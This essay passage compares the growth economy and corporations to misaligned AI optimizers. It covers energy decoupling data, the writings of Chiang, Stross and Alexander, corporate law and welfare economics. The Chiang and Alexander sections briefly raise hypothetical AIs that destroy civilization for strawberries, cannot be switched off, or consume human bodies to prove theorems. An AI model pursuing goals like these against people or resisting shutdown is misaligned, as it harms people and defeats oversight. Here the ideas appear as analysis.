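Even an elasticity of 0.6 wouldn't make energy the main source of recent growth. According to the IEA's *Demand for all fuels and technologies grew in 2025*, energy demand rose by 1.3 percent in 2025 and world GDP by 3.1 percent. Multiplying 1.3 by 0.6 gives about 0.8 percentage points, a quarter of the growth. Ayres has an answer, because he prefers to count *useful work*, the motion, heat and light that people get from fuel after losses, which can grow faster than fuel use when engines and power stations improve. But if so, a good part of growth comes from using energy more efficiently, and an economy might grow for some time on a constant energy supply.

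A single elasticity probably can't describe energy's importance, because losing energy can cut output much more than gaining energy raises it. A bakery that suddenly has twice as much gas bakes little more bread, but one with no gas bakes none. Hagens is right that energy's small share of costs is a poor guide to what a sudden shortage would do, but it doesn't follow that plentiful energy produced most economic growth.

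### Garrett's constant

The atmospheric scientist Tim Garrett proposes a much stricter link. He adds up the inflation-adjusted output of every year in history and calls the sum wealth, W. The rate at which the world uses energy, E, is then proportional to it:

E = λW

Hagens gives the constant λ as 9.7 milliwatts per 1990 dollar, with a margin of 0.3. Each year's output, Y, adds to wealth and nothing is ever subtracted, so the rate of energy use has to rise by λY every year. This is far more severe than energy use rising in proportion to output, because even an economy with constant output would need more energy each year. Energy use could level off only if output fell to zero.

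Garrett's sum is an odd measure of wealth because it counts a loaf eaten in 1850 as much as a bridge of the same price that still stands. He could answer that the loaf fed a person whose work and descendants are still part of the economy. The yearly prediction is easier to test. World output was roughly $23 trillion in 1990 and has since more than doubled in real terms, so the constant implies that energy use should now rise by at least 450 gigawatts a year. The IEA reports that it rose by 8 exajoules in 2025, which is about 250 gigawatts.

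The world uses energy at a rate of about 19,000 gigawatts, so a gap of 200 gigawatts in one year changes the ratio of E to W by only about 1 percent. Garrett's constant can therefore look constant for many years after the rule about yearly growth has stopped working, so its apparent stability is poor evidence that growth must use ever more energy.

### What countries have achieved

*Carbon decoupling* means that output grows faster than carbon dioxide emissions. It differs from energy decoupling because a country can cut its emissions without using less energy, for example by replacing coal with wind.

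The broadest survey of the evidence, *A systematic review of the evidence on decoupling of GDP, resource use and GHG emissions* (2020), by Helmut Haberl, Dominik Wiedenhofer and colleagues, covers 835 peer-reviewed studies. They found that relative decoupling was common for materials and carbon emissions. Absolute decoupling over long periods was rare, although some industrial countries had recently cut emissions while growing. Primary energy had decoupled from GDP largely to the extent that people had become better at converting it into useful work, but useful work itself had not commonly decoupled from GDP.

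This is the best evidence for something like Hagens's position. A defender can concede that GDP and fuel use don't rise in lockstep and still argue that GDP growth needs ever more useful work. How much this restricts growth depends on how much energy is currently wasted, which is a lot. The think tank Ember says in a foreword to the Energy Institute's review that two thirds of the world's energy supply is lost as heat, and that an electric vehicle needs less than a third of the energy of a comparable petrol or diesel one.

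Engineers can't remove all of that waste, but if they could, the present energy supply would yield three times as much useful work. Growth in useful work of 3 percent a year would use up that gain in 37 years. That is long enough to matter a great deal for climate policy, but it only delays Hagens's problem. After that, growth without more energy would require people to value things that take less useful work to make.

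Fossil fuels made up 86.2 percent of primary energy in 2025, a record low, according to Carbon Brief's *Six charts show how clean power was world’s largest source* (2026). But primary energy includes the heat that fuel loses in engines and power stations, so this share exaggerates how much clean energy people would need to replace fossil fuels.

Hagens acknowledges that more than 20 countries have cut greenhouse gas emissions while their economies grew, but replies that they exported their carbon-intensive manufacturing. Jefim Vogel and Jason Hickel tested a version of this objection in *Is green growth happening?* (2023), which covered 36 high-income countries from 2013 to 2019. They counted emissions by consumption, so the carbon from making an imported washing machine counts toward the total of the country that buys it. Eleven countries, including Britain, France, Germany and Sweden, had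 still cut emissions while their economies grew, so exporting factories can't be the whole explanation.

Vogel and Hickel calculate, however, that at the rates they had achieved, the 11 countries would on average need more than 220 years to cut emissions by 95 percent, and would meanwhile emit 27 times their fair share of what the world can emit while keeping warming to 1.5°C. That result depends on dividing the remaining emissions equally per person, which rich countries have never accepted, but 27 is such a large multiple that a division more generous to them would be unlikely to bring them within their share.

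*Global carbon budget* (2026), published by Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, counts 40 economies that significantly reduced fossil emissions while growing between 2016 and 2025, up from 22 in the previous decade. These 40 account for only 26 percent of the world's fossil emissions.

### The world in 2025 and 2026

World totals have an advantage over national totals, which can fall simply because factories move abroad. The figures for 2025 come from the IEA and the Energy Institute, which use different methods, so their figures differ somewhat. Only projections are available for 2026. The energy projections are the IEA's, as given in Rinnovabili's *Efficienza energetica 2026* (2026), and the emissions projection is from the Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026).

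| Change on the previous year | 2025 | 2026 (projected) |
|---|---|---|
| World GDP | +3.1% | about +3%, as the two rows below imply |
| Energy demand | +1.3% (IEA) or +1.7% (Energy Institute) | about zero |
| Energy per unit of GDP | nearly −2% | nearly −3% |
| Carbon dioxide from fossil fuels | +0.4% (IEA) or +1.1% (Energy Institute), energy-related only | −0.4% |

In 2025, then, both energy use and carbon emissions decoupled from GDP in relative but not absolute terms. Under the three-quarter power rule, energy demand should have risen by 2.3 percent, which is more than either organisation found. The IEA attributes part of the slowdown to milder summer heat, which reduced the use of air conditioning. Energy use per unit of GDP had fallen by only about 1.3 percent a year between 2019 and 2024, and the faster decline in 2025 was a return to the pace of the 2010s.

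The projections for 2026 appear to show a bigger break, with output growing while energy use stays flat, which couldn't happen if the two always had to rise together. But the year was abnormal because the conflict with Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, a main route for Gulf oil and gas, in late February. Rinnovabili reports the IEA's warning that part of the improvement came from households and firms that had to consume less because fuel was scarce or expensive. Infobae's *La eficiencia energética se acelera este año* (2026) cites fewer journeys and more use of public transport as examples. It adds that about 120 countries took steps to save energy, but only some 30 adopted long-term policies.

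A family that cancels a holiday because petrol is too expensive saves energy without becoming more efficient. So although the year refutes the strictest form of the necessity claim, it does not show that the world could repeat the result every year without hardship. An economist who shares Hagens's views might add that one year is a short test, and that a long shortage could do much more damage as firms use up their reserves.

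The projected 0.4 percent fall in emissions also warrants caution. The range runs from a fall of 1.5 percent to a rise of 0.6 percent, according to CSIRO, so emissions may not fall at all. The Global Carbon Project expects emissions from oil to drop by 1.9 percent, probably for a short time, and those from coal to rise by 0.6 percent. Corinne Le Quéré, who led part of the research, expects a rebound "when the oil tensions go away", according to Gulf News' *Fossil fuel emissions fall due to Iran war, renewables* (2026).

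The longer trend is better evidence than one year of war. According to the Global Carbon Project's *Key Targets 2025* (2025), growth in fossil emissions slowed from a peak of around 3 percent a year in the 2000s to 0.8 percent over the last decade. The world economy kept growing, and this substantial relative decoupling is hard to reconcile with a rigid link between GDP and carbon. But it is far too slow to keep warming below 1.5°C. For an even chance of staying under that limit, people can emit another 150 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, which CSIRO equates to less than four years of emissions at the 2026 rate.

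### Which link the argument needs

Hagens accepts that carbon can decouple from GDP if clean energy grows by more than total energy use. He then treats growth in total energy use as nearly the same as economic growth, which makes decoupling look much harder than it is. If energy demand had grown by 3 percent in 2025, clean sources would have had to add about 18 exajoules to keep fossil fuel use level. Demand grew by 8 exajoules, and the IEA estimates that low-emission sources met nearly 60 percent of that. This left a shortfall of a little over 3 exajoules, compared with about 13 if demand had grown by 3 percent and clean sources had added the same amount.

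His prediction that renewables will only add to fossil fuels is also starting to look doubtful, at least for electricity. The world generated slightly less electricity from fossil fuels in 2025 even though demand rose by 3 percent, and the Energy Institute's *Global electrification reaches tipping point as energy demand hits record highs* (2026) describes this as substitution. He was still right about the energy system as a whole that year, when coal, oil and gas use all increased.

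In his superorganism argument, Hagens expects scarce energy to force the economy to contract. This depends on a tight link between GDP and energy use, but the evidence supports a loose one. Total energy use still rises in nearly every normal year, but by much less than output, and the gap can widen when fuel becomes expensive. Hagens also claims that growth is incompatible with a stable climate, which depends on a lasting link between GDP and carbon emissions. That link is weakening, though not nearly fast enough to prevent serious harm.

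The claim that the growth economy is a misaligned optimizer could hold even if neither link is permanent, as long as growth keeps damaging things people value. Carbon is only one source of damage. An economy that ran entirely on solar power could still clear forests for farmland and dig up mountains for copper. Hagens's argument is stronger for materials. By his figures, the world's yearly extraction of fuels, ores, crops and other resources rose from 22 to 70 billion tonnes between 1970 and 2010, or 3.2-fold, while the economy grew about 3.5-fold, which means there was almost no decoupling in 40 years.

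## Corporations as slow AI: the arguments of Chiang and Stross

Hagens's argument is about the whole economy and depends heavily on energy. Ted Chiang and Charles Stross instead compare individual companies to AI, and their comparison doesn't depend on energy. Both made it in December 2017, and Stross told a reader that he had come across Chiang's essay halfway through writing his own talk. Chiang uses the comparison to explain why technologists fear AI, while Stross uses it to predict what AI will do.

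### Chiang's strawberry picker

Chiang begins with Elon Musk's example of an AI that picks strawberries and redesigns itself to pick more of them. Eventually it might conclude that the best way to do so is to destroy civilization and cover the earth in strawberry fields. Most people find this absurd, so Chiang asks why so many technologists take it seriously. He answers that they already work in organizations that behave this way. Start-ups try to grow exponentially and destroy their competitors until they have a monopoly. Chiang argues that people in Silicon Valley imagine superintelligence as capitalism without restraint, though the idea is so vague that they could as easily imagine a genie that solves all the world's problems, or a mathematician that proves theorems too abstract for any human to understand.

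Chiang then turns to *insight*, the psychologists' term for recognizing one's own condition. Musk's machine can solve problems that no human can, yet it never considers whether what it is doing is a good idea, as nearly every adult has done. Chiang found this combination odd until he realized that corporations already have it. Their managers can presumably reflect in this way, but he argues that under capitalism they gain nothing by it and learn to replace their own judgement of what is good with the market's. One of his examples is Uber, which wanted more drivers with new cars, so it persuaded people with bad credit to take out car loans and deducted the payments from their earnings.

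People who warn about AI tend to assume that nobody will be able to switch it off, and Chiang compares this to the attitude of an industry that has grown up almost unregulated. He takes the warnings to be sincere. If they were a ploy to distract the public from what technology companies do, he reasons, Mark Zuckerberg ought to be issuing the loudest ones, and Zuckerberg was complacent about AI. Chiang attributes the fears instead to an inability to think of moderation as a virtue.

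The weakest step in Chiang's argument is the one about insight. He says a superintelligent AI ought to realize that covering the planet in strawberry fields is in nobody's interest, including its own. But if the AI values only strawberries, the fields are in its interest. It could know how much its makers would hate the result and carry on. Similarly, a tobacco company can understand what cigarettes do to smokers but lack a reason to stop selling them. Chiang partly makes this point when he says that capitalism doesn't reward insight, and the comparison between AI and companies works better if it rests on rewards alone.

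That would be a problem for Chiang's remedy. He wants to keep capitalism but have companies experience the kind of wake-up call that sometimes leads a person to change course. But a taxi company that stops lending to drivers who can't afford the loans may end up with fewer cars than a rival that continues. Regulation, which Chiang also favours, avoids this competitive trap because it binds the rival too.

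In his 2023 New Yorker essay, *Will A.I. Become the New McKinsey?*, Chiang turns from what technologists imagine to what AI does for companies, and compares AI to a management consultancy. A chief executive who wants to dismiss a thousand people can pay consultants to recommend it and then present the dismissals as expert advice. Software could provide the same cover for less money. Chiang doubts that AI will develop goals of its own and stop people from switching it off, but he thinks it is dangerous to the extent that it increases the power of capitalism. He is arguing, far more directly than he did in 2017, that AI strengthens the growth economy. The consultancy comparison supports only part of this claim. An excuse helps a manager who has already decided what to do, but how much AI strengthens companies depends mainly on what new things it lets them do.

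### Stross's old, slow machines

Stross compared corporations to alien invaders before he compared them to AI. His novel *Accelerando* (2005) had already likened AIs to corporations. Its hostile AIs descend from trading systems and, as a reader of Slate Star Codex recalled, act like superintelligent corporate raiders. In December 2010 Stross wrote a blog post about why voters feel powerless. *Marx’s Theory of Alien Nation* (Frase, 2010) discussed it the same day, and the text survives in a repost, *Corperate Sociopathy and Utopia* (2010). Stross offered the "admittedly whimsical" hypothesis that corporations are hive organisms whose members subordinate their own goals to the hive's goals of growth, profitability and the avoidance of pain, which means lawsuits, prosecution or a fall in shareholder value. Because corporations can move to wherever wages and taxes are low, national politicians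 lose control of their economies. Ireland, for example, had just passed a brutal austerity budget but left its corporation tax unchanged for fear that multinationals would leave. Stross concluded that people were living in the aftermath of an alien invasion.

By 2017 Stross was describing corporations as AIs rather than aliens. He told the Chaos Communication Congress, a gathering of hackers in Leipzig, that artificial intelligence arrived sometime between 1553 and 1844. In 1844 Britain passed the Joint Stock Companies Act, which let people create a company by registering it for a fee. Before that, he said, they had needed a royal charter or an act of Parliament. He also quoted a legal treatise from the 1790s by Stewart Kyd, who defined a corporation as many individuals united in one body that outlives its members and can own property, make contracts and sue. Stross asked the audience whether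 that sounded like software.

Stross argues that corporations have an openly stated goal, such as making beer or selling life insurance, and a shared underlying goal of making money. A company that fails to make money goes bust or is taken over by a bigger one. He borrows Bostrom's point that the same means serve many ends, known as *instrumental convergence*, and compares making money to breathing. In his example, Musk's companies maximize batteries, rocket payloads and solar panels, and all of them are structured to maximize returns to shareholders.

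Stross uses "making money" to mean different things that can conflict, naming revenue, profit and shareholders' returns at different points as the hidden goal. A company that sells ten-dollar notes for nine dollars can raise its revenue without limit, but it won't make a profit. Uber, another of his examples, subsidized its drivers to put competing firms out of business, giving up profit now in the hope of more later. Shareholders' returns fit his examples best, because investors will put up with years of losses if they expect to sell their shares for more than they paid.

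Unlike most people who use the comparison, Stross also admits how poorly it fits. Corporations, unlike the machine in Bostrom's story, have several agendas at once: their stated business, profit, expansion into new areas, and the wishes of whoever is in charge. He sees the outline of a paperclip maximizer in the car industry only when it is taken together with oil, road building and accident insurance. He counts the 1.25 million road deaths each year as a side effect of the drive to sell cars.

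Governments restrain companies through regulators, and Stross gives two reasons why this often fails. One is *regulatory capture*, in which an industry gains control of the body meant to oversee it. An agency needs staff who understand the technology, and most of those people have worked in the industry. The head of the American communications regulator in 2017 had been a lawyer for the telephone company Verizon. The other reason is that regulation comes late. The European Union's directive on cookie notices, which tell people that a website is tracking them, took effect in 2011, when websites already had other ways to track people.

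Stross bases his predictions for AI on who pays for it. He thinks the decisive mistake was to fund the web through advertising. Advertisers want attention, and threats and outrage hold attention well, so the companies that sell advertising build software that finds out what will upset or excite each user. He expected this to lead to propaganda aimed at individual voters, faked video that viewers couldn't tell from the real thing, and apps that learn how to addict their users. His worst case is an app that locates members of a hated group and rewards its players for attacking them. He says an ordinary company could develop it without being extremist. A reader objected that no ordinary company wants its customers to attack people, so the developer would have to be a Nazi. That seems right about the app, though a company can profit from anger without wanting violence. Convincing fake video did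 arrive within the ten years he allowed.

In 2017 Stross saw little evidence that human-like, self-directed AI was coming. He was still sceptical in 2026, when he described language models as word-association mechanisms and saw no reason to credit them with sentience (quoted in *August 2026 AI links*, 2026). He also doesn't think a company needs a mind. *Artificial Intelligence* (2019) quotes a talk he gave at the University of Edinburgh, in which he used the example of the Boeing 787. The aircraft has about six million parts and no single engineer could design it, but Boeing has a process for designing, building and maintaining it that doesn't depend on any one person. Stross said that Boeing has no mind "as such" but works like a rules-based AI system. He added that corporations become more efficient when they replace fallible human components with automated ones. This gives companies a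 standing reason to adopt AI, so his point is close to the claim that AI strengthens the growth economy.

### What makes a company pursue profit

Neither writer explains in much detail why companies pursue profit so persistently. Five features of the ordinary public company do most of the work.

*Legal personality* makes the company a separate party that can own things and owe money, so the company can outlast everyone in it. If the chief executive resigns, the company still has its factories, debts and contracts, and the board appoints a successor.

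*Limited liability* means that shareholders can lose only what they paid for their shares. This lets companies raise money from thousands of strangers, but it also makes some harmful risks attractive to shareholders. Suppose a chemical company worth $100 million can start a process with a 90 percent chance of earning $20 million and a 10 percent chance of poisoning a river, which would do $500 million of damage. The process loses $32 million on average when everyone's gains and losses are counted (0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 500). But the shareholders can't lose more than the $100 million the company is worth, so they gain $8 million on average (0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 100). If the river is poisoned, the people along it bear the other $400 million of damage as an external cost.

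*Tradable shares* give a company's owners a common interest in the share price, even if they have never met. An owner who dislikes what the company does can sell to someone who doesn't mind, and the company carries on as before. *Executive pay* gives the managers the same interest. A manager with options to buy 100,000 shares at $50 makes $1 million if the price reaches $60 and loses nothing if it falls to $30, so options also encourage risk-taking.

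*Takeover* deals with managers who resist all this. Suppose a company would be worth $1 billion if run purely for profit, but its shares are worth only $700 million because the managers keep a loss-making factory open for the sake of the town. A bidder can pay $850 million, close the factory and gain $150 million. This is the sort of evidence needed under Flint's definition of an optimizer, because the market pushes the company back towards profit after conscientious managers have pushed it off course.

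These pressures are stronger on some companies than on others. A family firm with no traded shares can keep a factory open for as long as the family can afford to. Some founders of technology companies hold special shares with enough votes to block any takeover, and boards can adopt defences that make a hostile bid ruinously expensive. "The corporation" is therefore too broad a term for what Chiang and Stross describe, because their account fits companies with scattered shareholders and no takeover protection much better than it fits family firms.

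### What the law requires of directors

The law does not oblige directors to maximize profit, though people often add that claim when they compare corporations to programmed machines. Such a duty would make the comparison very close. Stross agrees with the writer Cory Doctorow that the supposed duty to put profit above all other considerations is a "lie".

In Britain, the Companies Act 2006 requires directors to act in the way they believe, in good faith, is most likely to promote the success of the company for the benefit of its shareholders as a whole. In doing so, they must consider the long term, employees, suppliers, customers, the community and the environment, among other things. Because the test is what the directors honestly believe, they have a lot of discretion.

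American directors must inform themselves before they decide (the duty of care) and must not enrich themselves at the company's expense (the duty of loyalty). If they meet those conditions, courts will rarely question whether a decision was profitable. In *Shlensky v. Wrigley* (1968), a shareholder in the Chicago Cubs baseball team sued because its president refused to install floodlights, although other teams made money from night games. The president allegedly thought that baseball was a daytime sport and that night games would harm the neighbourhood. An Illinois court declined to interfere. In *Burwell v. Hobby Lobby* (2014), the US Supreme Court remarked that corporate law does not require companies to pursue profit at the expense of everything else.

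The correction can also be overstated, because directors who openly reject the shareholders' interest can lose in court. Henry Ford lost in 1919 after he withheld dividends and spoke of spreading the benefits of his business to workers and customers. The Michigan Supreme Court ordered him to pay a dividend and said that a business exists primarily for its stockholders' profit, but it did not block his expansion plans. In 2010 a Delaware court struck down a takeover defence at the classified-advertising site Craigslist, whose directors had tried to protect its community culture from eBay, a minority shareholder. When a Delaware company is selling control for cash, its directors generally have to seek the best price. Directors can still be generous to a town if they can argue that it will help the company in the end, and they can nearly always make that argument.

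British directors must consider employees and neighbours, but these groups can't sue a director for ignoring them, while shareholders can sometimes sue on the company's behalf. So the law lets directors show a lot of restraint, but almost nobody outside the company can demand it. Since most of the pressure on directors comes from share prices, pay and takeovers, rewriting their legal duties would probably change less than reformers hope. Delaware has let companies adopt a public purpose alongside profit since 2013, but those that do still need investors.

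### When a company has aims of its own

In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit explain when saying that a company "wants" something is more than a figure of speech. In their account, an agent has beliefs about how things are and preferences about how they should be, and it acts on the two together in a reasonably consistent way. It doesn't have to be conscious. A group can meet these conditions, but not simply by adding up its members' opinions.

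Suppose a board of three will build a factory only if demand will last and the site is safe:

| | Demand will last | The site is safe | Build the factory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director is consistent, but a company that adopted every majority view would not be, because it would believe that both conditions hold and still refuse to build. To act coherently, it needs a procedure that overrules the majority on at least one question. For example, if the board voted only on the two conditions and followed the result, it would build a factory that two of its three directors oppose. List and Pettit conclude that a group's attitude on a question can't be inferred from its members' attitudes on that question, and that talk of group agents is therefore not redundant.

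By this standard, a well-run company is an agent with its own aims. It keeps accounts, adopts plans, and notices and responds when its actions contradict them. The argument doesn't require those aims to be selfish or commercial, since a university or a church can also be a group agent. The profit motive comes from features peculiar to companies, such as shares and takeovers. Stross's combination of carmakers, oil producers, road builders and insurers doesn't look like a group agent, because it has no board or common accounts, and nobody has to reconcile what one part believes with what another does. It could still be an optimizer in Flint's broader sense, which doesn't require beliefs.

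The economist Paul Krugman denied that the companies at the centre of the 2008 financial crisis had aims of their own. Futurismic (2010) contrasted his view with Stross's post about alien invaders. At Lehman Brothers, AIG and Anglo Irish Bank, Krugman saw greedy individuals rather than immortal hive minds. These people used the corporate form to enrich themselves and often brought their companies down in the process. A reader of the site instead compared a corporation to a car and said that if it crashes, the police should arrest the driver.

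Krugman's objection holds in those cases. A bank that collapses because its executives took bonuses for reckless lending hasn't served its own aims, and blaming the bank lets the executives off. But the objection doesn't apply to a company that keeps doing harm under one chief executive after another. The best evidence comes from changes in management. If new managers stop the harm and keep their jobs, the old managers were the problem, but if the board replaces them with people who resume it, the fault lies in how the company works, and prosecuting individuals won't be enough.

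### Alexander's reply to Chiang

In a January 2018 reply on Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander accepts that corporations resemble superintelligences but objects to using this to dismiss the fear of AI. He points out that people call the Pentagon's budget a black hole, but no astronomer ever took that as evidence about whether black holes exist. He considers Chiang's case worse because corporations and superintelligences really would work in similar ways, as stars and fusion power plants do, and a working example of a mechanism is, if anything, a reason to think that someone could build another.

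Alexander also objects to Chiang's diagnosis, which is in effect that technologists are *projecting*, or attributing to something else what they don't want to see in themselves. As a psychiatrist, he says he is very reluctant to conclude this about a patient he doesn't know well. He describes therapists who hear a woman say that her husband hates their children, decide that she must unconsciously hate them herself, and are then shocked to learn that the husband is abusing the children. He argues that projection can explain away any belief. He suggests that by the same reasoning, one could say Einstein's theories led to black holes because physicists themselves suck up everything around them, since famous physicists draw money away from the humanities.

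The history doesn't fit the diagnosis well either. Alexander says the theory came from Bostrom, at Oxford, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who he thinks was living in Chicago at the time. The technology industry, he says, took it up later. He adds that plenty of Hollywood celebrities worry about global warming, and that their bad behaviour has no bearing on the climate.

This is convincing as far as it goes. Asking why people hold a belief can be reasonable once there are good grounds for thinking it false, but the psychology can't supply those grounds. Chiang's essay contains only one argument that might, which is that superintelligence could take almost any form. Alexander doesn't discuss it, but his readers did. One replied that if a billion forms are equally likely, assuming that most of them are safe shows a lack of imagination. Another argued that Chiang's harmless mathematician, if it were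 powerful enough and cared only about proving theorems, would want to turn the atoms in human bodies into more of its own brain.

Several other readers thought Alexander had missed the point. They said Chiang was writing about capitalism and arguing that it is dangerous for the same kinds of reasons billionaires give for fearing AI. This would be an argument against fearing AI only if capitalism were harmless, and Chiang thinks the opposite. One of these readers also counted runaway capitalism as part of the danger from AI, because the most likely builders of a very powerful system are companies that put money first.

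They were right about the essay's main subject, but Chiang wasn't neutral about AI. He wrote that the fears, though genuine, need not "reflect a real threat", and that recent progress didn't make him worry about a superintelligence "waking up". He has since argued against superintelligence more directly in a New Yorker article. According to the University of Notre Dame, he examines the idea of an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI programs design ever better versions of themselves, and finds it less plausible the more closely he looks at its assumptions. In the 2017 essay, he more or less takes his conclusion about superintelligence for granted and explains why other people don't share it.

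### What follows from the likeness

The likeness between corporations and AI gives no reason to think that fears of AI are absurd, and it may even support them slightly. Chiang finds it ironic to hope for friendly AI when society has failed to teach corporations a sense of ethics. He is criticizing people who would rather think about robots than regulation. But people have struggled for centuries to direct organizations made of other people, who mostly share their values and can explain what they are doing, and that is hardly a reason to expect machines to be easier to direct.

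Chiang's inference about capitalism is sounder, although the comparison with AI adds little support for it. A lender that traps drivers in debt does harm whether or not it resembles an imaginary strawberry-picking AI. The comparison helps explain how such harm can happen without a villain, but it doesn't show that capitalism is unusually prone to it. Some of Alexander's readers complained that only someone looking for a culprit would single out corporations, because any economic system can reward the wrong things. A Soviet factory with a production target in tonnes, for example, had good reason to make its products too heavy.

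Stross uses the history of companies to predict how AI will behave. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* recommends his argument to economists as a template for thinking about AI, and one of Alexander's readers thought the corporation a better model of AI's motives than the human mind, with its emotions. For AI that a company owns and uses, the connection is more than an analogy, because the company pays for software that serves its aims, and those aims shape what the software does. Stross's predictions about advertising and addictive apps concern this kind of AI. His inference is much weaker for an AI that might act against its owner's wishes. A company pursues profit because of its shareholders, its managers' pay and the threat of takeover, and a computer program has none of these. What such a system pursued would depend on how its makers had trained it, and the history of companies offers little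 guidance on that.

Stross says that regulation works poorly against companies and would work even worse against true AIs, because they change too fast for the law to keep up. His account of the car shows that regulation can work, but slowly. In the 1930s, brakes on all four wheels were an optional extra. Cars still lacked standard seat belts in the 1950s and crumple zones in the 1970s. Governments eventually required safer cars, and manufacturers went on seeking profit while they built them.

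## Whether markets pursue a goal, and when it departs from human welfare

Share prices, executive pay and takeovers push large public companies towards profit. But most firms have no traded shares, and nobody designed the world economy. Critics who call the whole economy an optimizer need to identify a mechanism that works without a designer. They also need to show that the result is misaligned, since an economy could move steadily towards something people want.

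### Selection among firms

*Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (Alchian, 1950) explains orderly markets without assuming that anyone maximizes profit. Alchian thought managers couldn't maximize profit even if they tried, because when the future is uncertain, each plan has a range of possible profits, and the ranges overlap. If one plan has a higher average and another has a smaller spread, neither is "the maximum". But firms that make profits survive and those that make losses disappear, whatever their managers intended.

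Alchian imagines thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random. Only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which one can predict that all the traffic will soon be on it, although none of the travellers knew where the petrol was. If the stations then move to another road, the travellers stranded on the new road start driving again, so the traffic moves there even though no individual has changed course. By the same reasoning, a government can redirect an industry without improving anyone's character, because a tax or a ban changes which firms can survive.

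Selection can also favour harm that nobody intends. Suppose dyed cloth sells for 10 a metre. One dye works cleans its waste water and has costs of 11 a metre, while another tips its waste into the river and has costs of 9. The first loses money and closes. The owner of the second may love the river and never have heard of water treatment, but after a few years every surviving dye works pollutes, as if the industry had decided to.

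The pressure is weaker than the word "maximizer" suggests. Alchian stresses that a firm needs positive profits, not the largest possible ones, and that it has to beat only its actual rivals, just as the fastest runner wins a race even if all the runners loaf. If cloth sold for 12 a metre, both dye works would survive. Firms with few rivals can therefore act on scruples that lower their profits, but this freedom shrinks as competition increases. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) points out that most economic models make a much stronger assumption, that firms maximize profit with full knowledge of their technology and prices.

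Survival doesn't prove skill either. Alchian borrows an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stops when both players have again won the same number of tosses. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. A firm that has lasted a century may have been just as lucky. A market can therefore be full of profitable firms even if none of them is good at finding profit.

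### World output after 2009 and 2020

Selection for profit doesn't by itself make total output grow, because a bakery survives just as well by taking customers from the bakery across the street as by finding new ones. Whether the economy seeks growth is therefore a separate question, and Flint's definition suggests answering it by looking at what happens after a disturbance.

The world economy goes back to growing after a shock, but it doesn't fully return to its old path. Output fell by a little over 1 percent in 2009 and by about 3 percent in 2020, then grew by about 4.5 percent in 2010 and 6 percent in 2021. A return to growth is weak evidence that something is correcting the fall, because anything that drifts upwards will probably rise in the year after a bad one. Growth that is faster than usual is better evidence. If output had grown by 3 percent in both 2020 and 2021, it would have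 ended about 6 percent above its 2019 level, but it ended about 3 percent above. The shortfall had been about 6 percent at the end of 2020, so the world made up roughly half of it in a year. After 2009 it made up about a third of the shortfall in the first year and little of the rest, because growth then went back to around 3 percent. Emissions also rebounded as economies recovered from both shocks, as the climate scientist Corinne Le Quéré noted in remarks that Gulf News reported.

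A sceptic can reply that governments restored growth on purpose after 2008. Hagens himself describes how they and their central banks did it, by guaranteeing large banks, cutting interest rates to near or below zero, and expanding credit. People who choose growth and work hard for it don't seem to be caught in a system they can't control.

This matters little to whether the economy is an optimizer, but a lot to whether anyone could choose another target. The growth economy includes states, and a heating system is still an optimizer if somebody fitted the thermostat on purpose. In the spring of 2020, governments closed shops, schools and borders to save lives, knowing that output would fall. That is hard to reconcile with Hagens's remark that nobody is driving. Governments also borrowed enormous sums to keep firms and households solvent, and most lifted the closures as soon as they thought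 it was safe. So governments can put something else ahead of growth for some months, at great expense, but no large modern economy has tried to keep doing so for decades.

Japan's economy grew slowly for decades, even though its government and central bank tried hard to speed it up. After share and land prices collapsed in the early 1990s, growth dropped from around 4 percent a year to around 1 percent and stayed low for 30 years. The central bank cut interest rates to about zero in 1999, and the government borrowed until its debt exceeded twice the country's GDP.

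Part of the explanation is that Japan's working-age population has shrunk since the mid-1990s. Output per person of working age has grown at roughly the American rate, so by that measure Japan hardly stagnated. But a country has to cover its debts from its total output, which is also what Hagens connects with energy use. Japan's total output barely grew, yet the country remained rich and orderly, with unemployment below 6 percent throughout.

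All this suggests that the growth economy is a moderately strong optimizer. It recovers from shocks of a few percent, but only partly and with a lot of government help, and it can lose most of its growth rate where the workforce shrinks. There is considerably better evidence that competition moves firms towards profit.

### The welfare theorem

The standard defence of profit-seeking is that a firm usually has to sell people something they want. A baker who makes bad bread loses money. The first welfare theorem, which Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu established in the 1950s, is a precise version of this defence. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) treats the theorem as a result about alignment and states that it requires complete and perfectly competitive markets. Markets are complete if people can trade everything they care about, including future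 goods and effects on third parties. They are perfectly competitive if trading costs nothing, everyone has the same information, and nobody has market power. Under these conditions, voluntary trade leads to a *Pareto efficient* outcome, in which nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off.

No real economy meets these conditions. External costs violate the first, because a family downwind of a power station has no market in which to sell the right to pollute its air.

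Market power violates another condition. Suppose a company has the patent on a drug that costs 1 to make, and one patient would pay 10 for it and another 4. If the company has to charge everyone the same price, it earns 9 by selling to the first patient at 10, and only 6 by selling to both at 4. So the second patient goes without a drug that is worth four times what it costs to make.

People who don't yet exist can't trade, so nobody born in 2126 can bid for a stable climate today. Their interests still affect markets to a limited extent, since the owner of an oil field may leave oil in the ground if she expects a higher price later. But nobody owns the atmosphere, so nobody profits by preserving it for them.

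Two other objections would apply even if every condition held. The first is that the theorem takes people's wants as given. If a company designs a slot machine that creates a craving and then charges people to satisfy it, the trade counts as efficient, although many gamblers wish they had never started. The second is that, as Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain, a perfect market maximizes a weighted sum of everyone's welfare in which people who start with little have a low weight. A rich man who will pay 100 to heat his driveway gets the gas before a pensioner who can pay 20 to heat her bedroom, and the result is Pareto efficient. A second theorem holds that a society can reach any distribution it likes through perfect markets if it first redistributes what people own. In practice, governments mostly tax what people earn, which also affects how much they work.

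Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield add, in the market's favour, that any coherent idea of social welfare requires collective judgements about which values to pursue, so every economic system will be misaligned with somebody's values. Showing that markets fall short of a perfect standard is therefore not very informative. It is more useful to know how far short they fall and whether anyone can correct them.

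### A factory and its neighbours

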